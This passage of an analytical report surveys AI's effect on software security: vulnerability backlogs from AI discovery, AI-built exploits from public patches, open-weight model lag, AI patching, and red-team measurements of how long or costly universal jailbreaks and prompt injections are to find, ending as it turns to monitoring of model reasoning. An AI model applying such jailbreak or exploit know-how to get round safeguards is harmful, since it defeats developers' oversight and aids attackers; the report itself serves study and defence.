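Developers fixed 71% of OSS-Fuzz reports and 26% of syzbot reports within the first 90 days. This is the fairest comparison because both systems use fuzzing and predate AI discovery. The reporting channel may not explain the whole difference, since syzbot tests the Linux kernel, an unusually large and difficult project. But syzbot's low fix rate rules out AI as the reason that bulk reports go unfixed.

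Companies that search their own code are fixing more vulnerabilities. Oracle's July 2026 update patched 1,449, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft's patched a record 622, according to The Next Web. Such companies can slow their search or move more programmers to repairs when they fall behind, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library can do neither when a stranger sends 50 reports. The companies publish how many fixes they ship but not how many findings are still waiting, so their backlogs may have grown too.

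### Project Glasswing's queue

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of a backlog. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after a month the organisations had found more than 10,000 rated high or critical. Meanwhile, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and began reporting flaws to their maintainers.

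Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the first totals from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported vulnerabilities that had been patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Over these 23 weeks, new reports averaged about 149 a week and patches about 23. By the stability condition of the queue models, the backlog grows without limit at these rates until reports slow down or patching speeds up more than sixfold.

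Not every report awaiting a fix describes a real vulnerability. External security firms review some findings first and have confirmed 94.2% of those, but the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without this review. In May, its model rated only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports as high or critical, which may explain part of their 5% fix rate. The count of patches may also be too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November totals exclude many findings that turned out to be duplicates.

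There is also a backlog of findings that have not yet reached maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody had checked. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of the reviewed ones. Anthropic says that human review is the slowest step, and that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches.

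*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) disputes how serious the findings are. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own May figures show a similar gap. Of 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 62.4% at that level. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although its dashboard listed 421. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic says details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Outsiders can use its ledger to check each finding once the period of secrecy ends, but for now they have to take most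 of the totals on trust.

### What maintainers saw

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer program that many other programs use. In 2025, people sent him AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and only about 5% of all reports to curl proved valid. In January 2026, he announced that curl would stop paying for reports. By October, according to Lbath and colleagues, he was describing a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly of low or medium severity. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, 97% of reports proved valid.

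Better reports can mean more work for maintainers. They can often dismiss an invalid report quickly, but a valid one requires a patch, tests and a release. Suppose a project gets 100 reports a month, each takes an hour to check, and each valid one takes another ten hours to fix. The total is 150 hours a month if 5% of the reports are valid and 1,000 hours if 90% are.

Claude Mythos Preview's results on curl were more modest. Garrity reports that it produced five findings, and that Stenberg judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to conclude much from, but curl has been heavily examined, and a low yield would be expected if its easier flaws were already gone.

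### When several people find the same flaw

As flaws become easier to find, different parties are also more likely to find the same one, which undermines coordinated disclosure. The clearest case is the PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks in the autumn of 2026. Lbath and colleagues report that Amazon's security team detected attempts to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

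One famous collision cannot establish that the rate of rediscovery has changed, especially since PHP is an obvious target that many people would have chosen to search at the same time. But there are other signs that it has. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The Linux kernel's developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public. Maintainers then don't have to keep a bug secret when others may already know about it, but they also lose the chance to prepare a fix before the bug is public.

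### More flaws attacked

The times to exploit in CISA's catalogue have held steady, but attackers are probably exploiting more flaws. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September by Google Threat Intelligence Group, found that attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

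Per month, that is an increase of about 67%. By Epoch AI's counts, the number of records per month rose by about 79% over the same period, so attackers seem to be exploiting roughly the same share of a much larger total. VulnCheck also finds a stable share, of about 1.4%, and The Next Web reports 1.3% for flaws that AI discovered. (VulnCheck evidently defines exploitation more broadly than Google does, since 1.4% of the records published by August would be about 800 flaws.)

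Even if the share of flaws that need urgent action stays constant, a doubling in the number of real flaws would give defenders twice as many emergencies to find among twice as many records. Gamblin argued in May that the growth in records was no great burden, because fewer than 1% of the new entries from GitHub and VulnCheck met a reasonable threshold for urgent action. That was fair for a rise that consisted mostly of old entries with new numbers.

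Google's analysts attribute the increase to quick attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find AI more useful for working out a known flaw from its patch and public description than for discovering a new one. If so, patching itself causes some of the harm, because each additional patch reveals another flaw to attackers while some machines are still not updated.

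### Whether the surge will pass

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched through existing code. Lbath and colleagues cite an account of the Linux kernel maintainers' 2026 summit among the sources for this view. On this theory, decades of programming left many flaws that older tools could not find. AI finds them in one burst, and then only the flaws in new code remain, which developers can search for before release.

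There is some precedent for a decline in reports. Findings fell after the first wave when fuzzing and systematic audits were new, and careful auditing reduced the stock of old flaws in OpenBSD. Lbath and colleagues use this history to sketch a scenario in which reports peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months. Two years after the peak, reports would still arrive at between a fifth and a half of the peak rate.

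The November figures may be an early sign of such a peak. Records per day rose by about 26% from August to September, 10% from September to October and 5% from October to November. The number rated critical or high fell by about 500 in November, but that month also had about 600 more unrated records than October, so the fall may disappear once issuers rate them.

One slow month is weak evidence, and the slowdown may have little to do with how many flaws remain to be found. Many records appear only after a fix is ready, so the monthly count depends on how fast people can review, fix and publish flaws as well as on how many they find. If maintainers and issuers were working at full capacity in November, the number of new records would have levelled off while unprocessed discoveries accumulated. Anthropic's tens of thousands of unexamined candidates suggest that this is happening, at least to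 some extent.

Stenberg and Gaynor, by contrast, both argue that fixing flaws one at a time does not lead to software without flaws. The age data support them so far. If old code were running out of severe flaws, old flaws should make up a shrinking share of what people find, but through October their share was still growing.

Better models also keep finding vulnerabilities that earlier ones missed. By Gamblin's count, Mozilla patched 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found in Firefox 148. Two versions later, it found and fixed 271 with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, which could explain part of the twelvefold increase. Still, hundreds of flaws remained in a browser that AI had just searched. Most other software has not yet been searched with a model that strong. Lbath and colleagues found that only restricted systems had shown expert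 precision on code that specialists had already audited for years, and that public systems reached earlier milestones up to nine months after the first system did. As those abilities spread, more people will be able to run such searches, including some who don't intend to report what they find.

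## Controlled tests of how fast AI attack and repair abilities grow

Public records cannot show what AI systems would let attackers or defenders do, so researchers test the systems directly.

### Attack ability in hours of expert work

The British government already measures AI attack ability in hours of expert effort, a unit that could also apply to safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates to calculate the task length, in expert time, at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

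Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task. The institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year.

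The faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit, tests models on the broader skill of software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, it takes almost two years to get from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The jump is this large partly because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at these tasks.

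The test can no longer measure such models properly. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it cannot show at what task length Mythos Preview would start to fail. Six long tasks are also a very small sample, since a model that can solve only 70% of such tasks would have about a 12% chance of solving six chosen at random.

The token limit keeps results comparable over time, but those results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The institute could not tell whether the two models' results reflected a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

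### From public patch to working exploit

Reverse-engineering a patch to build an attack used to take scarce experts days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone, with their safeguards turned off.

The tests used 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 for the Windows kernel. For each patch, a model received the public patch and the software from before and after it, but had no internet access. The model first had to make the unpatched software crash, to show that it had found the flaw. Then it had to build a full exploit that took control. Each model had three attempts at each stage, and an automatic check confirmed the results.

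| Result | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Time to its first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Time until the last of them | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |
| Full exploits by Opus 4.8, the next best model | 2 | 0 |

The 5.7-hour figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched vulnerabilities.

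The extra speed does more harm if attackers were slower before. If silent updates halve the number of vulnerable machines every 27 days, about 46% are still vulnerable after a month and over 99% after six hours. Attackers who need six hours instead of a month therefore find about twice as many targets. But if they already needed only five days, the share of machines still vulnerable when they attack rises only from 88% to over 99%.

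The biggest change is therefore likely to be in flaws that previously took too much effort to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as "unlikely" or "less likely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of these 14, and a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

For Firefox, installing updates faster would not always have helped, because Mozilla publishes code changes before it releases the version that contains them. For these patches, the median gap was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour, 18 days before users could have installed the fix. Mozilla has since started releasing its small updates about once a week instead of once a month.

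The published times are best cases because they count only the fastest successful attempt on each flaw. The Firefox test also covered only the JavaScript component, whereas attacks on the whole browser usually combine several flaws. The Windows flaws let someone who already has access to the machine gain more privileges. A real attacker would still have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities shows no sign so far that attacks are coming sooner.

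Anthropic tested its own models, but an outside group got a similar result with an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working exploits from published but unreleased fixes for six Firefox versions, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

The time defenders gain from restricted access to Mythos Preview depends largely on how long an open-weight model takes to match it, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

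Four groups have estimated this delay. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on short tasks and in simulated company networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests. Epoch AI combined scores from several cyber benchmarks, and Lbath and colleagues used benchmarks and documented cases involving real software.

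| Source of the estimate | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined benchmark score of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented success on real software | 10 to 14 months |

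The last estimate is the longest because a result counts only after someone has applied a model to real software and published the outcome. Lbath and colleagues treat this estimate as an upper limit. The British institute found a delay of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the delay seems to have shortened.

Open-weight models may do better on public benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. The post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch AI's estimate to about a year. The British institute's estimate is less affected because the institute used its own tasks and networks.

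Even a short lag behind closed models can mean a large difference in ability when those models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in between. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The gap also varies with the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome. According to CAISI, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32%.

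By August, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had apparently caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one test of exploit development. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, was also giving access only to selected security partners at first.

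Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on one of the British institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro it cost $1.19, but that model did not get as far.

A four-month lead leaves little time to repair software. Makers have typically taken about 100 days to release a fix, so if a partner found a serious flaw on the first day, about 20 days would remain to install it. At the rate for silent updates, about 40% of machines would have the patch when an open-weight model of equal ability appeared. With a seven-month lead, about 94% would have it. If the partner found the flaw halfway through a four-month lead, the lead would end before the patch was released.

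Companies that search their own code can move faster than this, and attackers with the new model would still need time to find the same flaw. But the lead is so close to the normal repair time that a difference of a few months determines whether restricted access protects most users or only a minority. Lbath and colleagues advise defenders to assume that attackers already have these abilities.

### Patches written by AI

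AI repair abilities have followed the same path as discovery, but somewhat later. Lbath and colleagues date the first systems that could do each job on real software without human help and get most results correct to June 2025 for discovery and October 2025 for patching. The gap was longer for systems whose results were correct as often as an expert's, which came in August 2025 for discovery and September 2026 for patching. They think the 2026 date probably reflects how rarely anyone reports whether AI patches were correct.

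DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran an early large test, a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs. By 2025 such systems were also finding and patching real flaws in those programs. Lbath and colleagues treat success on the planted flaws as weaker evidence because the organisers made them for the competition.

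AI systems now score high on patching benchmarks. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites research systems that produce a "plausible" patch for more than 80% of the flaws in sets of C and C++ programs. Lbath and colleagues cite results from another benchmark, on which the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the flaws and two of OpenAI's closed models fixed 81% to 84%. On this measure, defenders without access to the best closed models lose very little. This gap in patching scores is much smaller than the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models in building exploits, but the patching scores may be so close only because most of the flaws are easy to fix.

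A plausible patch passes the available tests but may still be incorrect. Usually, the original attack must stop working and the program must still pass its existing tests. Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in Pixmill, the imaginary photo program, demonstrated it with a picture 20,000 pixels wide. An AI system writes a patch that rejects any picture wider than 10,000 pixels. The demonstration now fails and ordinary photographs still work, so the patch passes. But a very tall picture 9,000 pixels wide can still overflow the memory. A correct patch would compare the size of the whole picture with the memory available.

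AI can also help check patches. On one benchmark, a language model judging patches agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases. Suppose 80 patches pass the tests, 64 correct and 16 wrong, and the judge is right 85% of the time about both kinds. It would accept about 54 correct patches and 2 wrong ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from 20% to about 4%, but the judge would also reject about ten correct ones.

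Maintainers accept most of the AI patches for which figures exist. They merged 69% of those from Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet. They also merged all the backports that the developers of PortGPT, an AI system, submitted for the Linux kernel, though a backport only adapts an existing fix to an older version, which is easier than writing a new one. Sistany also cites a seller of repair tools that advertises acceptance rates of 60% to 70%. For comparison, Lbath and colleagues report that projects accepted 65% of the security updates that simpler automated tools proposed for outdated components.

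Acceptance does not prove that a patch is correct, since a maintainer can miss the same mistake as the tests. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes made by Defense Factory, which repairs software for the company's partners, were later rolled back. That is much lower than the roughly 11% of human programmers' first fixes that Li and Paxson estimated were incomplete or harmful, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because an incomplete patch usually breaks nothing and so gives nobody a reason to roll it back. Human programmers also typically took six months to correct an incomplete patch, and many of OpenAI's fixes were probably still too new for such problems to have shown up when it published its figure in September 2026.

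### Whether writing the patch is the slow step

Sistany argues that the backlog of unfixed flaws would not be temporary even if AI could write good patches within hours, because writing the patch was never the step that held up repair. Before a fix reaches users, a software maker has to work out what else the change affects, check that it breaks nothing, adapt it to older versions and schedule a release. Customers then have to install it. Sistany thinks these steps account for most of the cost.

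The time saved by writing patches faster depends on how much of the total repair time is spent writing them. Suppose a fix takes 100 days. A system that writes patches instantly would cut the total to 90 days if writing the patch had taken 10 days, and to 40 days if it had taken 60.

Sistany's main evidence is Verizon's study of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Organisations fully fixed 38% of them in 2024 but only 26% in 2025. The share they left untouched rose from 12% to 16%, and the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Meanwhile, the number of cases, counting each flaw on each machine, grew 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. If the percentages applied to those cases, organisations would have fixed about 22% more of them in 2025 than in 2024, but the number left unfixed would still have grown.

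These figures cover organisations installing patches that mostly existed already. They show that installation is slow, which better patch-writing could not change, but not which step is slowest for the makers who write the patches. Sistany acknowledges this and says that no maker publishes equivalent figures. The delays in getting Linux fixes onto Android phones are better evidence, because those fixes were finished months before the phones received them.

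Other evidence suggests the opposite. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly wanted time to design patches. Maintainers merged 69% of Patch the Planet's patches but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. If those figures are comparable, projects may be more willing to fix a flaw when someone else has written the patch. But Trail of Bits may have written patches mainly for the easier flaws, which would make the comparison weak evidence.

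AI may also speed up some of the other steps. PortGPT already does some of the work of adapting fixes to older versions, which Sistany lists among the expensive steps. Sistany agrees that AI could help with this and with predicting what a change will break, but complains that researchers give these problems far less attention than they give to writing patches.

Sistany's weaker claim is that better repair has not yet made up for faster discovery, and the Verizon figures support it. The stronger claim is that better patch-writing cannot make up for it. By Sistany's own account, this is an argument rather than a measurement, and it fails if writing patches is most of the work of repair. A breakdown of working hours for a few hundred fixes would largely settle the question, but Sistany knows of no published one. A trial could also test the claim by giving some maintainers a report with a finished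 patch and others only the report, then comparing how soon users get the fix.

Even if AI fixes 80% of the backlog of software flaws, it may remove much less than 80% of the risk, because the remaining flaws may be unusually dangerous. Software teams tend to fix the easy flaws first. The harder ones often come from a bad decision about how parts of a system trust each other, and those can be the most useful to attackers, though some memory errors are both easy to fix and very useful to attackers.

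### Networks without defenders and selected flaws

The strongest attack results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing. In the British institute's range The Last Ones, an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

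The institute then built harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A setup error gave the model a head start, and again no security team was watching.

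A security team could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then stopped the attack, only about 19% of attempts would succeed, even by a model that never made a mistake. With a 1% chance per step, about 72% would succeed. Neither range measures the chance of detection. At $50 an attempt, though, an attacker may not mind failing often. Even with a 19% success rate, trying five similar companies would give an attacker about a two in three chance of getting into at least one.

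Tests of repair have a comparable weakness. Each software flaw comes with a reliable way to trigger it and a set of tests for the patch, so someone has already done much of the difficult work. Maintainers often have to find the cause themselves, in programs whose tests cover only part of what users do. Repair tests also measure the percentage of flaws repaired, not how long the tasks would take an expert, so they do not give a doubling time to compare with the 4.7 months for attack. Lbath and colleagues found less evidence about repair than about discovery, and most of the evidence on whether AI can check its own patches came from the companies that built the systems.

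## Measurements of how hard AI safeguards are to break

Researchers also measure the strength of safeguards in hours of expert work. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), who attack AI systems to test them, record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the forbidden answers it produces are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The testers needed about 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours to break the second's.

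AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so these safeguards make misuse slower and more expensive but do not prevent it. A novice would probably need much longer than AISI's experts to find a jailbreak. AISI adds that a jailbreak does not directly measure danger, since the answer it produces may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

### Differences between developers and kinds of request

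Models available at the same time can also differ widely in how hard their safeguards are to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives examples from the work of AISI's red team, which Davies leads.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 42 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
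| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

Davies also found open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, about 15 times as easy to break as closed ones.

AISI found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Researchers once hoped that smarter models would understand harmful requests well enough to refuse them reliably. AISI used data from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, a security company, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The link may exist partly because the companies that build the most capable models can also afford better safeguards.

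AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. The competition did not measure effort, so it supports this conclusion only by making the rival explanation, the model's general ability, less likely. The comparison within a single model is better evidence. Its safeguards took 30 times as long to break for biology requests as for other requests, and general ability cannot explain the difference because the model was the same. Effort can, because companies had built extra defences for biology.

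Biology may also be easier to defend than computer security. AISI points out that a developer can block a type of request more freely if few people have a legitimate reason to make it. Many computer security requests are legitimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the harmful cases in a deliberately difficult biology test, but only 80.6% in the cyber test.

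### Comparing the two growth rates

A rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months is a 42-fold increase, or a doubling about every 1.1 months. AISI estimates that the cyber time horizon, the length of attack task that models can complete, doubles every 4.7 months. At those rates, safeguards become 42 times as hard to break in six months, while the time horizon grows 2.4-fold.

The two quantities are both in hours but measure different things, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that defence is winning. The time horizon describes tasks that a model completes one at a time. A universal jailbreak takes hours to find once, and the attacker can then reuse it until the developer blocks it. Someone who spends 7 hours finding one and then sends 1,000 harmful requests has spent an average of about 25 seconds per request.

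How well a safeguard that takes seven expert hours to break protects a model also depends on how scarce expert hours are. Claude Mythos Preview can already complete intrusion tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. If an AI system were equally good at finding jailbreaks, attackers could use it to do those seven hours of work instead of an expert.

The starting figure is a further problem. The first model fell to an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes cover finding and applying it. The 7 hours include inventing a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, and inventing it had taken 3 hours, the rise would have been 2.3-fold and the doubling time 4.9 months, slightly slower than the growth in attack ability. The test did not measure how long that would have taken. (For the public, of course, a model that falls to a known attack really is less safe.)

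Finally, the rate is based on two models and one kind of misuse. If the time had risen 42-fold again over the next six months, it would have reached almost 300 hours. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Safeguards against biological misuse may have continued to improve, but the earlier rate did not apply to leading models in general.

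Davies says the red team also improved, developing more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. A safeguard that takes six hours to break in 2026 may therefore be considerably stronger than one that took six hours in 2025.

### The price of an automated search

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with 1,500 attacks built mainly from publicly known techniques. They combined techniques at random for 1,000 attacks and with expert guidance for the other 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, four on weapons and one on cyberattacks.

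| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance made attacks on the two weaker models much more likely to be universal. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a universal jailbreak limited to cyberattacks cost $24 to find on Grok 4.5.

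The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so an attacker might succeed after several hundred more attempts or never. The figure also depends on what developers charge. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes the costs as API credits, the fees for sending requests to a model, so a developer that doubled its fees would double the cost of breaking its model without improving the safeguards.

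Newer models were not always harder to break. The experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but they found as many or more on the newer model in each of the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, older models from the two stronger developers, had already scored zero, so the test is too easy to show whether those developers' safeguards have improved since.

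### Jailbreaks that a fixed list of attacks misses

According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, the model family that includes Sol. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable.

The results differ mainly because FAR.AI used a fixed list of attacks, while AISI's testers could spend hours adapting to one system. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal and tries again. Even the expert-guided attacks were not tailored to any particular model.

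OpenAI also gave AISI's testers information that a criminal would not have: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful content, and that model's verdict on each attempt in real time. An outsider with the same skills would probably need longer, so "within hours" understates how well the safeguards protect against real attackers.

FAR.AI also tested later than AISI. Before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported. FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of 13 July, so it faced safeguards that had already benefited from AISI's work. AISI still expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

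Automated search can find jailbreaks if it is large and adaptive enough. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for them, equivalent to one processor running for 80 years. With the best jailbreak it found, an attacker could complete 10% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark, compared with 84% using the model without safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened its defences, that jailbreak no longer worked on any of the tasks.

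GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. FAR.AI found none with its fixed attacks. FAR.AI's price therefore applies to low-effort attackers, and AISI's hours apply to skilled attackers with inside information. Most serious attackers probably fall between the two.

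### Stronger safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released eight weeks earlier.

This probably overstates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed jailbreak tests consist of prompts that other AI models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. But at least some of the gain is real, because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, and Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers.

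The measured size of an improvement can depend heavily on who designs the test. OpenAI also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to try to take control of an AI agent that reads it. In OpenAI's own test, the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In Gray Swan's test, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests count failures differently, and OpenAI's also uses the type of automated attacker that OpenAI trained Astra to resist.

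AI's ability to attack systems rose at the same time. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its highest category of cyber risk, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. So the safeguards had time to catch up partly because OpenAI delayed the model, which a company under more competitive pressure might not do.

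### Average and weakest-model security

An attacker who can choose between models only has to break one. If the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test cost exactly $14,000 each to break, the average for all four would be about $7,100. Doubling the cost of breaking those two would raise the average to about $14,100, but an attacker could still break the weakest model for $58.

A cheap jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model gives bad advice. Protection against a given kind of harm therefore depends on the lowest jailbreak price among the models capable enough to help with it. That price falls sharply whenever a poorly protected model becomes that capable. Open-weight models have been matching the cyber abilities of the best closed models within roughly 4 to 14 months.

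Strong safeguards on the best models can still delay misuse, as can restricted access. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers cannot easily use it. The benefit is temporary even if nobody breaks the safeguards, because less protected models catch up.

The buffer also assumes that the safeguards are working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, notes that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in one of its filters for chemical and biological requests. A test of how long it takes to defeat a filter cannot show whether the company has it switched on for all users.

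### Oversight through visible reasoning

Developers can have one AI model read another's written reasoning and step in if the text suggests a harmful plan. This safety technique has become less effective. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

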